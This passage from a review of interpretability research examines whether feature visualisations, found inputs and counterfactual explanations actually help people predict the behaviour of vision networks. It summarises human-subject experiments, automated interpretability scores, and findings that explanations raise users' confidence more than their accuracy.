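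The comparison helps rule out images that have nothing to do with ordinary behaviour. In the thesis, though, agreement is judged by eye, and someone who sees both pictures together will easily find a resemblance. A more convincing test would be to have people match found images to the right photographs among several sets.

A match also confirms behaviour only near the top of the range, since the photographs are the ones with the highest activations. Geirhos and colleagues say that their theorems extend to this case, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently nearby. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies directions that represent concepts, cites earlier advice from Fong and Vedaldi to show images from several parts of the range. Such a selection would expose a unit like the face neuron. Including each image's activation would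 also reveal the difference between *x* and *x* to the 20th power.

### How much trust each use needs

Finding a model's limitations does not require any of the three premises. If a classifier labels a found picture of an empty bird feeder "hummingbird", it has made a mistake, whether or not the picture strongly activates any unit or the network processes it the way it processes natural images.

For debugging, a found input also has to lead to guesses about ordinary inputs that are right often enough to be worth testing. From the picture, one might guess that the classifier will make the same mistake with photographs of real feeders, which may be wrong. If one in four such guesses is right, testing 20 of them will reveal about five faults, and the other 15 tests will find nothing. Neuhaus and colleagues ran this kind of test when they looked for real photographs of feeders without birds.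 *Don't trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, and advises against using it to confirm them. A good score in the search can't replace the test on natural inputs, since gibberish fitted the data fairly well in the comparison of SALVE with other text optimisers.

An explanation needs all three premises. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, and someone claims it did so because of the feeder. The confirmed fault isn't enough to establish this. The relevant unit also has to respond to feeders as they appear in ordinary photographs, and its response has to affect the decision in this one. If the logit for "hummingbird" is 15, of which the feeder contributes 5, and the next highest logit is 9, the classifier would still have chosen "hummingbird" without the feeder, though with less confidence.

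An explanation of a unit's general behaviour needs a broader test. A researcher could write down what the found image implies about the unit, predict its response to photographs chosen at random from the whole range, and count the errors. If the predictions are accurate, the evidence for the explanation is the unit's responses to the photographs, not the found image that provided the idea.

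## Whether people predict a network better after seeing found inputs

A found image can accurately show what a network responds to and still be useless to people, as when it consists only of the faint patterns that ordinary classifiers rely on. A clear image can also mislead people, for example if it shows a cow on grass but the unit responds only to the grass.

A found input is useful if people predict the network's behaviour better with it than without it. To measure this, researchers need a control group that doesn't see the found input, because people can often guess well from the test images alone.

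### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first experiments of this kind on units inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit in GoogLeNet and nine that activate it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The example images were either photographs from ImageNet or found images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

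In the first experiment, with ten people, found images helped, but less than the photographs that Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Participants were right 82% of the time with found images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no examples. With photographs, they were also more confident when they answered correctly, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on convolutional networks did no better than others. Choosing units known for clear visualisations didn't help significantly either. Participants' opinions of the found images varied widely, and a few called them exhausting to understand.

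### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim in *Feature Visualization* that found images separate causes from mere correlations. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a grey or coloured square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

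The table compares this experiment with the two earlier ones. Chance is 50% in every row.

| Task | Participants | No examples | Found images | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two photographs, first experiment | 10 | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | 23 | – | 72% | 91% |
| One photograph, two covered areas | 50 per condition | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The 2021 study had 323 online participants. Only the group shown no examples scored significantly differently from the others. Mixing found images with photographs didn't help further, and neither did blurring everything in a photograph except its most important part. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so inattention probably doesn't explain the participants' low accuracy.

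The control group was right 60% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have been right about 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible. People who saw found images did only about 4 points better than that. The test may understate the value of found images, though, because a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters.

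*Sparks of Explainability* describes a similar test that had 174 participants and included MACO among the methods. The type of visualisation significantly affected how often people chose correctly. The test used units from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class, so the result may not carry over to units inside the network.

### Newer and larger networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task to compare nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 units.

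When shown photographs as examples, people predicted all the networks with about 80% accuracy, and none was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, by then almost ten years old. Found images helped less than photographs for every network where the researchers compared the two. They helped more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, as one would expect, since such networks produce clearer images, but photographs were still far more helpful for the adversarially trained network.

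These scores came from the easiest possible test, since one photograph was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other among the least. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy then fell almost to chance with found images and also dropped sharply with photographs. The participants had evidently learned something about the unit's strongest activations but little about the rest of its range, a gap that Geirhos and colleagues' theorems describe.

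### Why photographs have an advantage

The test images in these experiments are photographs too, so people can match them to other photographs without knowing what the unit detects. Suppose again that a unit responds only to grass and its top photographs all show cows on grass. If the test offers a cow in a meadow and a truck on a road, someone who wrongly thinks the unit detects cows will still choose correctly.

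Covering parts of a single photograph makes simple matching harder, because both copies show the same scene. In that task, neither photographs nor found images helped people more than the other, which suggests that some of the photographs' earlier advantage came from simple matching.

Familiarity may also matter. In the 2021 experiment, people who had seen unmodified photographs agreed with one another more than people who had seen found images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people extract more consistent information from familiar kinds of image.

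Borowski and colleagues consider the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage in their test. They reply that an explanation should show how units behave on natural inputs. Supporters of found images had also claimed that these images show more precisely what a unit detects because they are not limited to natural images. Borowski and colleagues' reply is convincing if someone uses a found image to explain ordinary behaviour.

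But a search is also meant to find inputs that a dataset lacks, and none of these tasks measures that. If no photograph in the collection contains a trigger, dataset examples can't reveal it, and a test made from the same collection won't show whether participants know about it. The trojan survey came closer to measuring this benefit, because its participants had to identify the planted trigger.

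### Right answers by elimination

People can also succeed at the two-photograph task by working out what a unit does not respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Compared with the 50% expected by chance, 62 people were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50, and 46 people 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer.

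Raw scores are therefore a poor way to rank networks. In the 2023 comparison, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the order reverses. Another reasonable correction divides each gain by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This gives a near tie, with 57.5% for the ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer.

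Elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs over found images. When Borowski and colleagues showed people only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, 73% of answers were still correct with photographs, compared with 64% with found images.

Colin and colleagues asked participants either to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected an SAE latent to be active, or to describe the latent in their own words. Neither task had a wrong option that participants could eliminate. A click scored 50 if it landed on a spot with average activation and 100 if it landed on the peak. The analysis covers 377 people and six vision transformers.

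An ordinary transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86 for clicks. Four newer models of about the same size, trained for a broad range of uses, scored between 71 and 80, and people also described their latents less accurately. The finding that newer networks are no easier to understand therefore also holds for a different task and for SAE latents instead of neurons. However, all participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the MACO image contributed.

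Colin and colleagues also report no significant correlation between a network's performance and how well people understand it. With only six networks, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since even a rank correlation of −0.77 between accuracy at labelling the parts of an image and the quality of people's descriptions wasn't statistically significant.

### Replacing the participants with software

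Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. The following year, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares how similar images look. For each test photograph, the program computes

*d* = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

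If *d*₁ belongs to the correct photograph and *d*₂ to the other, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

σ(α × (*d*₁ − *d*₂))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human answers. For example, if *d*₁ is 0.3, *d*₂ is −0.1 and α is 5, the probability is 0.88. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average over 20 such tasks.

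With photographs as examples, the score correlated at 0.98 with human accuracy across networks and at 0.80 across individual units. Each unit's human score came from only about 30 answers, and the noise in them limits the correlation across units to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick units that it rated very easy or very hard, and tested them on 236 new participants. The correlation was 0.85. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and found that more accurate networks tended to have lower scores.

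The program predicts people's results almost as well as the noise allows, even though it has no information about the unit and only compares how images look. People may be solving the task in much the same way. If so, a high score would show that the photographs that excite a unit look alike, but not that anyone understands what the unit computes.

Earlier substitutes were less successful. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) found that measures computed without people did not reflect what helps people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an older measure of image similarity, which matched human judgements well only for the earlier layers of a ResNet50.

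### Predicting how strongly a unit responds

Asking people which of two inputs produces a stronger response doesn't test whether they know the shape of a unit's response. The larger *x* is always the right choice for the two units that respond with *x* and with *x* to the 20th power, so a person could get every answer right while believing the units are identical. Asking for the strength of the response would expose this mistake. If someone predicted *x* for the second unit, their predictions would have a correlation of only 0.50 with the true responses for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1.

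Researchers already use such a test for language models. A second language model reads a description of an SAE latent and predicts its activation on pieces of text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in automated scores comes from choices in the pipeline that produces them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines shortcuts in the test data that could let a scorer do well regardless of the description.

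In *FIND* (2023), language models and human judges picked the example of a function's behaviour that fitted a written description, and they agreed where common knowledge was enough for the task. People can also predict activation levels themselves, but this is slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average for two latents of a vision model.

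### Clear images without predictions

Görgün and colleagues evaluated VITAL with 58 people, who did three tasks:

- They rated from 1 to 5 how well a found image fitted the name of its class.
- They rated how well an image for an inner unit fitted the image patches that excite the unit most.
- They described a class image in their own words, and a text model measured how close their answer was to the class name.

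VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the last task, descriptions of even its poorer images had a similarity of nearly 0.5 to the class name, compared with 0.25 for the other methods. This is good evidence that people can recognise what VITAL's images show.

However, none of the tasks asked people to predict what the network would do. An ordinary photograph of a goldfish would get the highest rating as an image for "goldfish", although it reveals nothing about how the network recognises one. The second task also favours VITAL, because its search makes an image resemble the kind of patches that participants compared it with.

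### Counterfactuals and the model's next decision

Research on counterfactuals has relied even more on measures that don't involve people. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane, in which only about 21% of 100 studies included a human evaluation. The usual substitute is proximity, or how little the counterfactual changes the input. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with 20 people, whose preferred counterfactual matched the one chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases.

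Preferences and ratings don't show whether people understand the model. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, asks participants how understandable, plausible and satisfying an explanation is. Someone could rate a counterfactual highly on all three and still be unable to predict the model's decision about the next applicant.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures understanding against a control group that received no explanations. Counterfactuals that give a range of values improved understanding significantly, but ordinary ones, which give a single alternative value, did not. In the loan example, an applicant might learn that any income from £45,000 to £60,000 would lead to approval, rather than only that £45,000 would. A range covers more of the model's behaviour, as do the regions of corrections that Zhang and colleagues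 compute.

The same paper warns that explanations may help people interpret single predictions without enabling them to replicate the model's decisions. It also notes that an earlier study's average accuracy of about 81% is hard to interpret because that study had no control group.

Counterfactuals can still help people make their own decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactuals significantly improved participants' performance on a task, especially for those told that the model was inaccurate. All participants used the same model, so the warning may have made people examine the explanations more carefully.

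### Confidence and accuracy

Explanations may raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy, though the clearest sign of this comes from written explanations rather than found inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

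Colin and colleagues found that people's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding of vision models. People were most confident when describing latents of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and their confidence averaged 3.68 out of 5. But of the six networks, DINOv2 ranked last for clicks and for agreement between people's descriptions, and second to last for how well the descriptions fitted the images.

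Found images didn't produce this kind of overconfidence in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. People were less accurate with found images than with photographs, but they were also less confident, even when they were right.
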